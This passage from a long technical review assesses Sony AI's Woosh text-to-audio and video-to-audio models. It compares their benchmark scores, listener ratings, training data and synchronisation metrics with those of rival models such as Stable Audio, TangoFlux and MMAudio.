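| Stable Audio Open Small | 0.500 | 0.277 | 3.10 ± 1.12 | 3.55 ± 1.00 | 0.24 s |
| Small (sound effects) | 0.395 | 0.351 | 3.35 ± 1.39 | 3.25 ± 1.45 | 0.41 s |
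| Medium | 0.369 | 0.369 | 3.65 ± 1.14 | 3.95 ± 1.23 | 0.60 s |
| Large | 0.358 | 0.370 | 3.60 ± 0.94 | 3.85 ± 1.04 | 0.64 s |

The paper's claim that the Stable Audio 3 models "consistently outperform all baselines" holds for the automatic scores but not for the listener ratings. Listeners preferred Woosh-Flow to the small sound-effects model on both questions, and they rated the medium and large models only 0.05 to 0.20 points higher than Woosh-Flow.

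The paper doesn't give the number of ratings per model, but every average is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests 20. If so, and if the figures after ± are standard deviations, the difference in quality between Woosh-Flow and the medium model is 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.37, so it could easily be chance. The gaps between Woosh-Flow and its fast copy, 0.35 for quality and 0.60 for matching the text, could also be chance, although both point the same way as Sony AI's automatic scores. Woosh-Flow's lead of 1.10 over TangoFlux in quality is about three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be chance.

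Some features of the test favoured Stability AI's models. The company added the label "TrackType: SFX" to the prompts for the Stable Audio 3 models because it had found that this significantly improves their output. It had also trained those models with a loss that rewards agreement between text and sound, as measured by a CLAP model, and both automatic measures in the test rely on LAION-CLAP. The five-second limit, however, favoured Woosh, which can't generate longer clips from text.

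TangoFlux's last place in FAD is surprising because the model may have trained on some of the test sounds. Its main training set, WavCaps, includes recordings from the same BBC archive.

### Why listeners and automatic scores disagreed about Woosh-Flow

Woosh-Flow ranks sixth of the eight models on FAD but third on listeners' ratings of quality. Stable Audio Open has a clearly better FAD (0.501 against 0.580), yet listeners rated it half a point lower than Woosh-Flow on both questions.

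*Stable Audio 3* attributes the mismatch to Woosh-Flow's band-limited output, which lacks part of the frequency range. A shortage of treble would shift every generated clip in the same direction, moving the set's average away from that of the BBC recordings, though a listener who hears one clip at a time might barely notice.

This finding is awkward for a model that Sony AI promotes for its 48 kHz output. A high sampling rate allows high frequencies but doesn't guarantee that the generator will produce them. The training data may be the cause, since more than a quarter of the recordings lack the highest frequencies. The paper doesn't report where Woosh-Flow's output cuts off, so readers can't check this explanation against its figures.

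Variety could also partly explain why FAD and the human ratings disagree. FAD penalises a model whose clips are too alike, but people who rate individual clips can't detect this. Strong guidance reduced variety in Ho and Salimans's image experiments, and it might do the same in Woosh-Flow. The disagreement could also be due to chance, because there were few ratings.

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch when ten audio experts rated ten samples from each model. The experts gave TangoFlux 3.51 out of 5 for quality and another model, EzAudio, 3.16, but EzAudio had the better FD, 15.0 against 20.7. TangoFlux did better on a second Fréchet distance based on a different network, so changing the network alone reversed the order.

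### Generation time

Woosh-Flow took 1.92 seconds to generate a five-second clip in Stability AI's test, about the same as TangoFlux. Woosh-DFlow was the fastest model in the table at 0.06 seconds, 32 times as fast as Woosh-Flow. At that speed, a designer could generate 16 candidate sounds in about a second.

Woosh-DFlow's speed is less of an advantage for longer sounds. Two minutes of audio would require 24 clips, which would take about 1.4 seconds to generate one after another, and someone would still have to join them. The small Stable Audio 3 model generates two minutes in one go in 0.47 seconds. That model can also generate a five-second clip in 0.017 seconds with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up neural networks, but *Stable Audio 3* gives no accelerated time for Woosh.

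Timings for the same model vary between papers. The 12.3 seconds for Stable Audio Open looks slow, since Evans and colleagues reported 20 steps a second on an older processor, the H100. At that rate, 100 steps would take five seconds. *MFlowAudio* (Dai, Chen and Chauhan, 2026) reports 5.2 seconds on an RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers. Software and settings evidently matter as much as hardware.

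### Scores from different papers

The AudioCaps scores that many papers report can't be used to compare Woosh with models that Sony AI didn't test. The table shows why by listing the FD (with OpenL3) and CLAP scores for the same two rivals in four papers.

| Test on AudioCaps | Generated clips | Length | Stable Audio Open: FD | Stable Audio Open: CLAP | TangoFlux: FD | TangoFlux: CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
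| Evans and colleagues | 4,875 | 10 s | 78.2 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Hung and colleagues | 886 | 10 s | 89.2 | 0.291 | 75.1 | 0.480 |
| Dai and colleagues | 4,352 | 10 s | 109.0 | 0.344 | 102.9 | 0.499 |
| Hadjeres and colleagues | 950 | 5 s | 150.1 | 0.146 | 131.9 | 0.347 |

Woosh-Flow had a better FD than TangoFlux when Sony AI tested both under the same conditions, at 109.1 against 132 (lower is better). TangoFlux's developers reported 75.1 in their own test, but that score isn't directly comparable with Woosh-Flow's. The papers differ in the number and length of the clips, the guidance settings and the scoring software, and any of these can change the result.

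TangoFlux ranked ahead of Stable Audio Open on AudioCaps in all three papers that tested both, although the models' scores varied between papers. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more useful than the scores themselves.

### Text-to-audio models in autumn 2026

TangoFlux and Stable Audio Open were more than a year old when Sony AI published its results, and other models now beat them on AudioCaps. Shi and colleagues compared several models using the TangoFlux test procedure. EzAudio had an FD of 38, about half TangoFlux's 75. Shi and colleagues' own model, Unite-Audio, had the highest CLAP score, 0.534, with a generator about a third the size of Woosh-Flow's.

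These results are a weaker measure of sound-effect quality than they seem. Shi and colleagues trained Unite-Audio on 16 kHz audio, which seriously limits it for sound effects but doesn't stop it from doing well on AudioCaps.

Models are also getting smaller. Liu and colleagues' TinyAudio has 87 million parameters in total, less than a tenth of the number Woosh uses to generate sound from text. Their ten experts rated it about the same as TangoFlux, at 3.56 against 3.51 for quality and 3.52 against 3.60 for matching the text. Newer models aren't always better, though. *MiDashengLM-Gen* (2026) describes a system for speech, music and sound effects that does much worse than TangoFlux on AudioCaps, with a Fréchet audio distance of 5.01 against 2.26. The paper attributes this to training on mixed scenes and speech instead of sound effects alone.

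None of these AudioCaps comparisons includes Woosh, so its position among the newer models is unknown. *AutoSynth* (October 2026), a paper on turning sounds and descriptions into editable synthesizer settings, uses the public Woosh-Flow to make some of its test sounds. It also uses Woosh-Flow and the medium Stable Audio 3 model as reference points for what direct generation from text can achieve.

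## Did the licensed libraries produce a better model?

Sony AI licensed professional libraries because it believes that, as Missoum says in the company's announcement, "in order to get good quality output, you need good quality input." Sony AI also says in the announcement that the private version "significantly outperforms public alternatives" on professional sound effects, and GamesBeat repeats the claim almost word for word.

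The evidence comes from two tests in the technical report. In a search test on professional sound effects, the private version wins by a wide margin. In a generation test on the same recordings, it beats other companies' models but beats the public Woosh-Flow on only one of three measures.

### Finding a sound from its description

In the search test, Woosh-CLAP ranks every recording in the test set by how well it matches a written description. The score is the share of descriptions for which the right recording ranks in the top ten.

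| Version of Woosh-CLAP | InternalSFX | AudioCaps-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 65.5% | 16.7% |
| Public | 19.8% | 54.6% |
| Random guessing | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Each version does more than three times as well as the other on the kind of sound it was trained on. The private version is therefore a much better search model for a library of professional effects, but not a better one in general. Sony AI had already worked on searching such libraries. Its *Behind the Sound How AI Is Enhancing Audio Search* describes a model that the company trained on libraries from BOOM and Pro Sound Effects, partly to learn the vocabulary that sound designers use.

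Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) saw a milder version of the same trade-off with LAION-CLAP, which they describe in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*. They first trained a model on AudioCaps and Clotho, a set of captioned Freesound recordings, then added about 630,000 recordings from other sources. The model's top-ten score on Clotho rose from 43.9% to 52.3%, while its AudioCaps score fell from 83.2% to 81.2%.

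### A misprint in the comparison with LAION-CLAP

Sony AI also tested LAION-CLAP on InternalSFX. The technical report lists its scores as 0.280 for the top five and 0.188 for the top ten. These scores cannot both be correct, because any recording in the top five is also in the top ten.

The error affects one of the report's headline results, the private version's 248% gain over LAION-CLAP, which is based on comparing 65.5% with 18.8%. If the two LAION-CLAP scores were swapped, the correct comparison is with 28.0%, and the gain is 134%.

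The most likely explanation is that the two InternalSFX scores were swapped. *SonicCaps*, which shares two of its four authors with Woosh, tested LAION-CLAP on a different set of commercial effects. The model scored 23.5% for the top five and 34.8% for the top ten, so the top-ten score was 1.48 times the top-five score. Swapping the two InternalSFX scores gives a ratio of 1.49.

The private version leads by a wide margin either way, but the public version's 19.8% is slightly better than 18.8% and much worse than 28.0%, so the public Woosh-CLAP probably trails LAION-CLAP on professional effects. One possible reason is the training data. About 118,000 of the 633,526 recordings that Wu and colleagues collected came from sources other than Freesound, including effects libraries from the BBC, Paramount and the game-audio company Sonniss.

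### Generating professional effects

The table compares the two versions of each text-to-audio model. Lower is better for FD and KL, and higher is better for the CLAP score.

| Model | InternalSFX: FD | InternalSFX: KL | InternalSFX: CLAP | AudioCaps: FD | AudioCaps: KL | AudioCaps: CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woosh-Flow, private | 246.9 | 2.348 | 0.301 | 213.8 | 4.238 | 0.182 |
| Woosh-Flow, public | 282.7 | 2.248 | 0.375 | 109.1 | 1.599 | 0.372 |
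| Woosh-DFlow, private | 270.9 | 2.651 | 0.257 | 276.2 | 4.748 | 0.154 |
| Woosh-DFlow, public | 322.5 | 2.404 | 0.309 | 132.1 | 1.836 | 0.323 |

Whether the announcement is right depends on what "public alternatives" means. On InternalSFX, the private Woosh-Flow beats Stable Audio Open and TangoFlux on all three measures, with an FD 28% lower than Stable Audio Open's and 35% lower than TangoFlux's. Against the closest public alternative, the public Woosh-Flow, it does better on FD (13% lower) but worse on KL (4% higher) and CLAP score (20% lower). Sony AI gives one score per model with no margin of error, so "significantly" can't refer to a statistical test.

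The fast private copy has a better FD on professional effects than the full public model, though it runs the network four times instead of about 140. However, its KL and CLAP score are the worst of the four Woosh models.

On AudioCaps, the private Woosh-Flow does badly, with an FD almost twice the public version's and well above Stable Audio Open's 150.1. TangoFlux does much better, with an FD of 131.9 and a CLAP score of 0.347, nearly double the private model's 0.182, although the text of the technical report describes their performance there as comparable.

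Part of the problem may be the text encoder rather than the generator. The private generator presumably gets its prompts through the private Woosh-CLAP, which is poor at matching everyday captions with recordings. A generator that could produce convincing applause would still fail if the text encoder encoded "A crowd applauds" poorly. Sony AI reports no test that pairs one version's generator with the other's text encoder.

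### Do the measures favour the public version?

Sony AI suspects that the mixed results on InternalSFX reflect bias in two of the metrics. KL depends on the PaSST classifier and the CLAP score on LAION-CLAP. Both networks were trained on public recordings, which may bias them when they are applied to commercial material. Sony AI gives more weight to FD, which it calls the only "model-agnostic" measure of the three.

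That description is wrong, because FD depends on OpenL3, a network that other researchers trained on YouTube videos from AudioSet. But OpenL3 learned by matching sounds with pictures, without captions or labels, so unfamiliar professional vocabulary can't affect it.

The search test supports Sony AI's suspicion about the CLAP score. The private Woosh-CLAP found 65.5% of the InternalSFX recordings from their descriptions, while LAION-CLAP found at most 28.0%, so the descriptions contain useful information that LAION-CLAP often misses. If it doesn't connect "INT" on a label with "interior", it can't give a generator a higher score for making a door sound as though it is indoors.

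LAION-CLAP and the public Woosh-Flow may also make the same mistakes, because both learned largely from Freesound recordings and their uploaders' descriptions. If both associate a technical term with the same wrong sound, the public Woosh-Flow will generate that sound and LAION-CLAP will give it a good score.

However, LAION-CLAP has had some exposure to professional effects. Several of the libraries that Wu and colleagues used, including Sonniss and Paramount, had file names as captions, which probably resemble the terse labels in Sony AI's licensed libraries. But there was little of this material. All sources other than Freesound made up 19% of the collection, and less than 5% of the 2.5 million recordings available once Wu and colleagues added AudioSet.

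The argument is weaker for KL, which compares each generated clip with the real recording for the same prompt. If PaSST is unreliable on studio recordings, it will make errors on the real clip too, and the two errors may partly cancel out. The two versions also have nearly the same KL.

More fundamentally, the CLAP score is a poor guide to human opinion even on everyday sounds. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared LAION-CLAP's scores with listeners' ratings of how well 2,405 clips matched their captions. The clips were real AudioCaps recordings and the output of four generators. The correlation was only 0.28, where 1 would mean that the scores and ratings put the clips in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. For clips from one generator, Tango 2, it was 0.14.

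*SonicCaps* reports an even weaker result from a study in which 25 people rated pairs of captions for the same recording. The difference between two captions' LAION-CLAP scores correlated at −0.07 with the difference in their ratings, so the scores did not help predict which caption people would prefer.

These studies make the public version's higher CLAP score weaker evidence that people would find its sounds a better match. They don't show that LAION-CLAP favours the public version, though. Random errors in individual scores would mostly cancel out over thousands of clips, so only a consistent bias would change the averages.

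Sony AI could learn more about the possible bias by calculating the CLAP score of the real InternalSFX recordings. If they scored below the public version's 0.375, LAION-CLAP would be scoring generated imitations above the professional originals, and its score for the private version would be weak evidence.

### Other explanations for the private version's lead

InternalSFX resembles the licensed libraries, so the private version would have an advantage on this test even if the licensed recordings were no better than the public ones. Its better FD therefore doesn't prove that higher-quality recordings made a better generator.

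The AudioCaps results fit this explanation. If professional recordings had taught Woosh to make better sounds of every kind, its FD should not have doubled on everyday sounds. Resemblance to professional effects is still valuable to a sound designer, but it provides less support for Missoum's general rule about input and output.

The public version's missing treble could also account for some of the gap. The private version's lead in FD is about the same size as Stable Audio Open's lead over the public Woosh-Flow in the *Stable Audio 3* test, but listeners in that test rated Woosh-Flow higher. A lead of this size evidently doesn't guarantee better ratings, although the two tests used different networks to calculate FD.

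The private version also had more training data. Its libraries hold about 1 million recordings, compared with 517,000 for the public generator. It probably had about twice as many hours of audio, too. The Freesound recordings that Wu and colleagues trained on last 22 seconds on average. If that holds for Sony AI's selection, the public generator had about 2,700 hours of audio and the private one had 5,500. If both versions went through their data 300 times, the private one also trained for twice as long.

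But more data and longer training can't be the whole explanation. They would normally improve results on both test sets, or at least not worsen them, yet the private version did much worse on AudioCaps.

The style of the descriptions is another possible cause, and there is experimental evidence on this, at least for search. *SonicCaps* trained a series of models with the same design as Woosh-CLAP on the same public recordings, changing only the captions. It tested them on 1,500 commercial sound effects from three internal collections.

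| Captions used in training | Commercial effects: right sound in top ten | AudioCaps: right sound in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Existing captions | 32.6% | 82.4% |
| One new, more detailed caption per recording | 32.7% | 84.2% |
| Existing captions plus about 24 new ones per recording | 43.2% | 91.3% |

An AI model wrote the new captions using each recording and its original description. Listeners preferred the detailed new captions to the existing ones, but using them alone made almost no difference to search on commercial effects. Search improved when the captions were more varied. The largest set combined full sentences, rewordings, short phrases and simple tags, so the model learned several ways to describe each sound.

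The public version's weakness on professional effects may therefore come partly from a narrow range of captions, which Sony AI could fix without licensing more audio. Varied captions also improved results on both test sets, whereas training on the licensed libraries improved results on one and worsened them on the other.

Captions probably don't explain the whole gap. The best model in this experiment reached 43.2% when searching 1,500 recordings, while the private Woosh-CLAP reached 65.5% when searching 5,000, which should be harder. But the test sets contain different sounds and descriptions, so this comparison is rough. The experiment also didn't test generation, where more varied captions could have a larger or smaller effect.

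### What listeners can judge for themselves

Sony AI has not published listener ratings of the private version. Missoum told GamesBeat that professionals at game studios were evaluating the model and giving feedback, but the article doesn't report their verdict.

Anyone can compare the models on the private version's demo page, where Hadjeres and colleagues present five prompts, each with a clip from Stable Audio Open, TangoFlux, and the public and private versions of Woosh-Flow. The prompts describe a coffee grinder, timpani, a kayak, a pencil sharpener and a "Dark computer voice saying hi". They suit a comparison because they ask for specific details that a listener can check, such as whether the timpani's pitch bends as the pedal moves or whether the pencil sharpener sounds empty.

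The page also has spectrograms of the clips, which offer a rough check on the missing treble. If a clip lacks high frequencies, the top of its spectrogram will be dark or empty.

Twenty clips are far too few to settle the question, and the developers chose the prompts. The clips are also labeled, so listeners who know which one came from the private version may expect it to sound better. The page has no real recordings for comparison.

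### An experiment that would separate the causes

The two versions of Woosh differ in their recordings, the style of their descriptions and the amount of data. Sony AI could measure the effect of each difference by training four generators and changing one of these at a time.

| Recordings | Descriptions | Number of recordings | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyday sentences | 517,000 | – |
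| Professional | Everyday sentences | 517,000 | Recordings |
| Professional | Library labels | 517,000 | Style of description |
| Professional | Library labels | 1 million | Quantity |

All four generators would need the same autoencoder, the same number of training steps and a text encoder trained on both styles of description. The test prompts should also come in both styles, so that no generator has the advantage of familiar wording.

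Professional recordings differ from public ones in content as well as technical quality. To separate these two factors, one could train a fifth generator on professional recordings with background noise added and frequencies above 16 kHz removed. If it did nearly as well as the one trained on the clean originals, technical quality would matter less than Sony AI believes.

Sound designers should then rate the results without knowing which generator made each clip, with some real recordings mixed in. Their ratings would also show whether FD or the CLAP score better predicts what professionals prefer.

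Only a company with access to the licensed libraries could run the full experiment. Other researchers could test how descriptions affect generation, because the captions from *SonicCaps* are public and cover about 700,000 recordings. They could train two generators on the same recordings, one with the original captions and one with the new ones, and compare the results on professional prompts.

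## How does Woosh make sound for a video, and how well?

Woosh-VFlow takes the timing of sounds from the video, because a text prompt for footsteps on concrete can't specify exactly when each foot lands. Sony AI built it by adding a video stream to the text and audio streams of Woosh-Flow and training the enlarged network further.

Sony AI tested Woosh-VFlow against MMAudio, an earlier open model that the company had helped develop. Woosh-VFlow's output, taken as a set, was closer to real recordings in every test, but MMAudio usually scored better on synchronisation.

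### From video frames to footsteps

One clip on the demo page by Hadjeres and colleagues shows two people in costume walking down a basement hallway. To generate their footsteps, Woosh first runs the video through Synchformer, a sync-detection network.

In *Synchformer*, Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2024) cut videos into 0.64-second segments and trained a network to match the picture in each segment with the sound from the same moment. The wrong answers included sounds from other moments of the same video, so the network had to learn to tell a foot in the air from a foot hitting the floor, for example, and not just recognise that someone was walking.

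Woosh uses only the half of Synchformer that processes pictures, and this half produces 24 embeddings per second of video. A linear layer converts each embedding to 1,024 numbers, the width of Woosh's transformer. An eight-second clip has 192 video embeddings and 800 columns of audio latent.

In the first six transformer blocks, the video stream has its own weights for queries, keys and values. It also has its own feed-forward network, which processes each position separately after attention. These additions account for about 69 million of the 76 million parameters that Woosh-VFlow has beyond Woosh-Flow. The attention formula is the same as in Woosh-Flow, but its queries, keys and values now come from all three streams:

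Q = [Q text, Q video, Q audio], and likewise for K and V

A column of audio can therefore draw on the word "concrete" in the prompt, the video embedding for the moment the foot lands, and the sound of the previous footstep, all in a single calculation.

The video stream has 24 positions per second and the audio stream has 100, so the same moment has a different position number in each. A footstep three seconds into the clip is at video position 72 but audio position 300. With ordinary position codes, video position 72 would line up with audio position 72, which is only 0.72 seconds into the sound. Sony AI therefore rescales the video codes by 100/24, so that video position 72 gets the same code as audio position 300.

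Cheng, Ishii and colleagues (2024) used the same features and a similar rescaling in *MMAudio*, and measured how much each helped. Their smallest model's average timing error, as estimated by software, was 0.973 seconds without Synchformer features and 0.483 seconds with them. Using ordinary position codes instead of rescaled ones raised the error only to 0.496 seconds. If Woosh behaves similarly, most of its timing accuracy comes from the Synchformer features.

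MMAudio also uses visual features from CLIP, an image-recognition model, to help identify what is in the scene. The technical report on Woosh mentions only Synchformer. Woosh-VFlow therefore has to infer both what is happening and when from features designed mainly for timing, with help from the caption if there is one.

### Training and machine-written captions

Sony AI built the video model from the finished Woosh-Flow, which could already generate sound. About half of the examples in its further training were videos with sound, and the rest were sound alone, with zeros in place of the video features.

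Mixing in sound-only examples gives the model far more material than the video datasets alone. This clearly helped MMAudio. When Cheng and colleagues left out the captioned sound-only recordings, their model began to overfit, its estimated timing error rose from 0.483 to 0.562 seconds, and its FD rose from 70 to 77.

Sony AI also removed the video at random from one training example in ten so that the model can predict both with and without video, as guidance requires.

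The captions that came with the video datasets were poor descriptions of sound. VGGSound has short labels such as "dog baying", which Hadjeres and colleagues found were often inaccurate or incomplete. The game dataset's captions described the picture. Sony AI therefore had Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, describe the soundtracks in five-second windows, with a new window starting every 2.5 seconds. One rewritten caption on the demo page mentions faint speech behind a barking dog.

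Training used either the original label or a new caption, with equal probability, for each VGGSound example, and only new captions for the game clips. Hadjeres and colleagues don't report how accurate the new captions are.

The Woosh paper says the VGGSound captions were used only for training, but one of its VGGSound tests uses them too. The game test appears to use similar captions, judging by the demo page. This makes those tests easier, because Qwen3-Omni wrote the captions after processing the real soundtrack. A sound designer with a silent video has no such description unless they write one.

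Sony AI trained the fast version, Woosh-DVFlow, to generate in four steps using almost the same MeanFlow method as for Woosh-DFlow. This time, it distilled the model on VGGSound alone, where every example has text, video and sound, and increased the weight of the adversarial loss because the video stream had made training unstable. The technical report doesn't include the new weight.

### Measuring the match between sound and picture

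The video tests use FD, KL and the CLAP score again, plus two measures that compare the sound with the picture.

*ImageBind similarity* (IB) measures how well the sound suits what is on screen. ImageBind is a model that places images and sounds in one space, much as CLAP does for text and sounds. The score is the average cosine similarity between the soundtrack and video frames taken every two seconds, and higher is better. Late footsteps should still score well over a video of someone walking.

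*DeSync* estimates how many seconds the sound is out of sync with the picture, so lower is better. Synchformer makes the estimate by choosing one of 21 offsets, from −2 to +2 seconds in steps of 0.2. Sony AI followed the procedure of Cheng and colleagues, which applies Synchformer to the first and last 4.8 seconds of a clip and averages the results.

Synchformer makes many mistakes. In a test by Iashin and colleagues on videos with only occasional visible events, it chose the right offset 46.8% of the time and came within one increment of it 67.1% of the time. Regular footsteps are also a problem because, at two steps a second, a soundtrack half a second late puts each sound on the next footfall and can look almost perfectly synchronised.

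### Results against MMAudio

The main test set is FoleyBench, which contains 5,000 clips from YouTube and Vimeo. Dixit, Saito and colleagues (2025) built it by using software to remove clips with speech or music, then having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro discard those whose sounds did not come from visible actions. From a hand-checked sample, they estimate that 72% of the remaining clips meet their standard. Only 25.5% of the available VGGSound test clips passed the same filters, so FoleyBench is the better test of sound effects.

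Each cell in the table gives the score for Woosh-VFlow (413 million parameters), then the score for MMAudio-M, the medium version of MMAudio (621 million).

| Test and input | FD (lower is better) | KL (lower) | IB (higher) | DeSync (lower) | CLAP (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoleyBench, with caption | 24.1 / 30.5 | 1.77 / 1.98 | 0.293 / 0.297 | 0.575 / 0.400 | 0.325 / 0.292 |
| FoleyBench, video only | 34.4 / 38.5 | 2.40 / 2.47 | 0.269 / 0.268 | 0.602 / 0.439 | 0.176 / 0.195 |
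| Game videos, with caption | 11.2 / 87.2 | 1.01 / 2.27 | 0.327 / 0.215 | 0.913 / 0.927 | 0.202 / 0.240 |
| Game videos, video only | 11.8 / 86.7 | 1.38 / 2.76 | 0.336 / 0.207 | 0.893 / 0.926 | 0.123 / 0.107 |
| VGGSound, original label | 25.7 / 30.5 | 1.69 / 1.41 | 0.282 / 0.329 | 0.633 / 0.449 | 0.278 / 0.224 |
| VGGSound, new caption | 19.4 / 31.4 | 1.34 / 1.54 | 0.270 / 0.309 | 0.620 / 0.448 | 0.161 / 0.166 |
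| VGGSound, video only | 20.8 / 30.5 | 2.12 / 1.85 | 0.286 / 0.320 | 0.577 / 0.436 | 0.136 / 0.162 |

On FoleyBench with captions, Woosh-VFlow's FD is 21% lower than MMAudio-M's and its KL is 11% lower, while their IB scores are almost equal. Without captions, its lead shrinks to 11% on FD and 3% on KL. This is good evidence that Woosh-VFlow produces more realistic sound, since neither developer lists FoleyBench as training data and MMAudio scored best on nearly every measure when Dixit and colleagues tested 12 models.

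Woosh-VFlow compares less favourably with MMAudio-M on VGGSound, which both models trained on. MMAudio-M scores better on KL, IB and DeSync with the original labels, and on everything except FD with no text. Woosh-VFlow's output as a whole is closer to the real recordings (FD), but MMAudio-M more often makes the right kind of sound for a particular video (KL).

MMAudio-M has the lower KL with VGGSound's original labels, but Woosh-VFlow overtakes it with the new captions. Training probably explains much of this reversal. Cheng and colleagues trained MMAudio with the original labels, while Woosh-VFlow was trained with Qwen3-Omni's captions half the time.

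On VGGSound, Woosh-VFlow has its best IB and DeSync scores with no text, and its lowest IB score with the new captions. These results don't support Hadjeres and colleagues' claim that better captions lead to sound that matches the video more closely in meaning and timing. Text also slightly worsened both measures on the game videos, but it improved both on FoleyBench. One possible reason is that FoleyBench's captions describe the visible scene, while Qwen3-Omni's can mention sounds from off screen.

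Woosh-VFlow's smaller size gives it little advantage over MMAudio. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a 157-million-parameter version of MMAudio did almost as well as the medium version, with an FD of 65 against 62 and the same DeSync score to two decimal places.

Woosh-DVFlow loses less in distillation than Woosh-DFlow did. On FoleyBench with captions, its FD is only 1% higher than Woosh-VFlow's, and its KL is 3% higher. Its DeSync score is 13% worse, at 0.647. It also still leads on game videos (an FD of 10.9 with captions), although Sony AI distilled it without game clips. The technical report gives no generation times for either video model.

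MMAudio, the rival model, and FoleyBench, the main test set, both have links to Sony. Yuki Mitsufuji co-wrote the papers on Woosh, MMAudio and FoleyBench, and four of MMAudio's six authors worked at Sony AI. Sony AI therefore compared its new video model only with one that its own researchers had helped to build, though this doesn't make the comparison unfair.

### The game videos

Woosh-VFlow's largest win is the weakest evidence for its design, because Sony AI trained it on clips from the same dataset as the test clips, whereas Cheng and colleagues list no game footage among MMAudio's training data. Hadjeres and colleagues acknowledge that this gives their model a significant advantage.

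The training and test clips share games as well as a style. *SoundReactor*, the Sony paper that defined the test set, describes splitting each game's clips between training and testing in a constant ratio, so Woosh-VFlow could learn the footstep and weapon sounds of the games it is tested on. The paper doesn't mention keeping clips from one source video together, so some test clips may come from the same play session as training clips.

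Models trained on the same footage make for a fairer comparison, and *SoundReactor* reports scores for two. Its own model scored 1.57 on KL at best, and an older model, V-AURA, scored 1.96 after retraining on the game clips. Woosh-VFlow did better than both, scoring 1.38 without captions, but its lead over them is much smaller than its lead over MMAudio-M (2.76). The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate papers. SoundReactor's model also has a harder task because it works live and can't use later frames.

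### Is Woosh worse at timing?

MMAudio-M has a better DeSync score than Woosh in all five tests on everyday video, with a gap of 0.175 seconds on FoleyBench with captions. Hadjeres and colleagues argue that DeSync is unreliable and report it only because other papers do.

The scores for real recordings support them. DeSync gives the original FoleyBench soundtracks 0.628, which is worse than either model's score. It gives the original game soundtracks 0.942, as if they were almost a second out of sync. Choosing among the 21 offsets at random would average 1.05, so DeSync is close to guesswork on game footage, and the small differences between models there mean very little.

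Listeners' ratings also disagreed with DeSync scores on game footage. *SoundReactor* reports that V-AURA had a slightly better DeSync score than the paper's own model (0.982 against 1.04), but 17 people rated V-AURA's timing much lower, at 50.5 out of 100 against 64.3.

DeSync works better on everyday video. In *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, Sharma and Tapadiya (2026) shifted the sound in 75 well-synchronised clips by known amounts and checked whether the scores worsened as the shift grew. On a scale from 0 (no response) to 1 (a perfect response), DeSync reached 0.84, while three other measures reached between 0.16 and 0.39.

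However, DeSync hardly agreed (0.07) with PEAVS, software trained to predict how people rate synchronisation. The other measures did little better, reaching 0.20 at most. Sharma and Tapadiya recommend DeSync for timing but advise against relying on any single score.

Hadjeres and colleagues also suspect that MMAudio does well on DeSync because it adjusts each frame of audio directly with features from Synchformer, which is also used to compute the DeSync score. Woosh-VFlow uses the same features, but applies them through attention. When Cheng and colleagues tried a similar arrangement in MMAudio, its DeSync score barely changed, from 0.483 to 0.490, so direct adjustment is unlikely to explain most of Woosh-VFlow's deficit.

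MMAudio's timing also did well in two tests that don't use Synchformer for scoring. Cheng and colleagues tested it on Greatest Hits, a set of videos of people striking objects with a drumstick, and compared when sounds began in the real and generated audio. The medium model's accuracy was 72%, compared with 69% for the best earlier model and 59% for V-AURA. In a listening study in the supplement to *MMAudio* (2025), people rated the largest version's timing 4.46 out of 5, while V-AURA came second with 3.65.

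Sony AI has published no comparable evidence for Woosh-VFlow. Hadjeres and colleagues write only that they inspected some game samples and noticed no timing problems. They don't give the number of clips or listeners, and the inspection didn't cover everyday video, where the DeSync gap is largest.

On the available evidence, MMAudio probably synchronises sound with everyday video better than Woosh does. It is unclear whether viewers would notice the difference. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people can detect errors as small as 25 milliseconds, while the smallest step DeSync can measure is 200 milliseconds.

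### Video-to-audio models in 2026

Sony AI compared Woosh-VFlow with only one rival, leaving out several other systems. *VividAudio*, a November 2026 paper on generating sound for videos with several events, cites HunyuanVideo-Foley, Kling-Foley, ThinkSound and PrismAudio, among others. How Woosh-VFlow compares with them is unknown.

MMAudio has remained a common point of comparison since Woosh came out. *WavFlow* (May 2026) calls MMAudio's largest version the state of the art and reports matching its DeSync score of 0.44. *FoleyGenEx* (June 2026) reports better sound quality than MMAudio on VGGSound, with similar timing. No outside test of Woosh-VFlow seems to have been published as of early December 2026, so the available results are Sony AI's own.

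Newer benchmarks could reveal weaknesses that average scores hide. Dixit and colleagues found that MMAudio's timing was better on short, distinct sounds, such as impacts and footsteps, than on other clips, but its sound quality was much worse, with a Fréchet audio distance of 16.4 compared with 9.0. Sony AI published only overall FoleyBench scores, so it is unclear whether Woosh-VFlow has the same weakness.

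It is also unclear how much these models use the picture. In *Benchmarking Single-Factor Physical Video-to-Audio Generation*, Li, Gururani and colleagues (2026) made pairs of videos that differ in one physical respect, such as how full a jar is, and checked whether the pitch of the generated sound changed as it should. According to NVIDIA's *FlatSounds benchmark overview*, the tests showed that current models rely more on captions than on the picture, often making the timing worse. Woosh-VFlow's VGGSound scores fit that pattern, since text worsened the timing there too.

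In *VidAudio-Bench*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate the two influences by testing models twice, once with only a general instruction to make synchronised sound effects and once with a description that a language model wrote from the silent video. Neither input draws on the real soundtrack, unlike the captions that Qwen3-Omni wrote for Sony AI. Zhang, Gao and colleagues also checked their measures against human preferences.

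Other researchers are moving beyond generating sound effects separately. *Foley-Omni* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates speech, effects and music together as one soundtrack. *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that generate video and sound at the same time. Given "footsteps on gravel", such a model produces both the video of someone walking and the sound of their steps. Woosh-VFlow does a narrower job, but it is still useful to anyone who has finished footage without sound.

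The demo page has 32 videos, each with the real soundtrack beside versions by MMAudio, Woosh-VFlow and Woosh-DVFlow. Visitors can check whether each footstep in the hallway clip is in time with the video and sounds like concrete, with and without the caption.

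## Who can use Woosh, and does it suit professional sound design?

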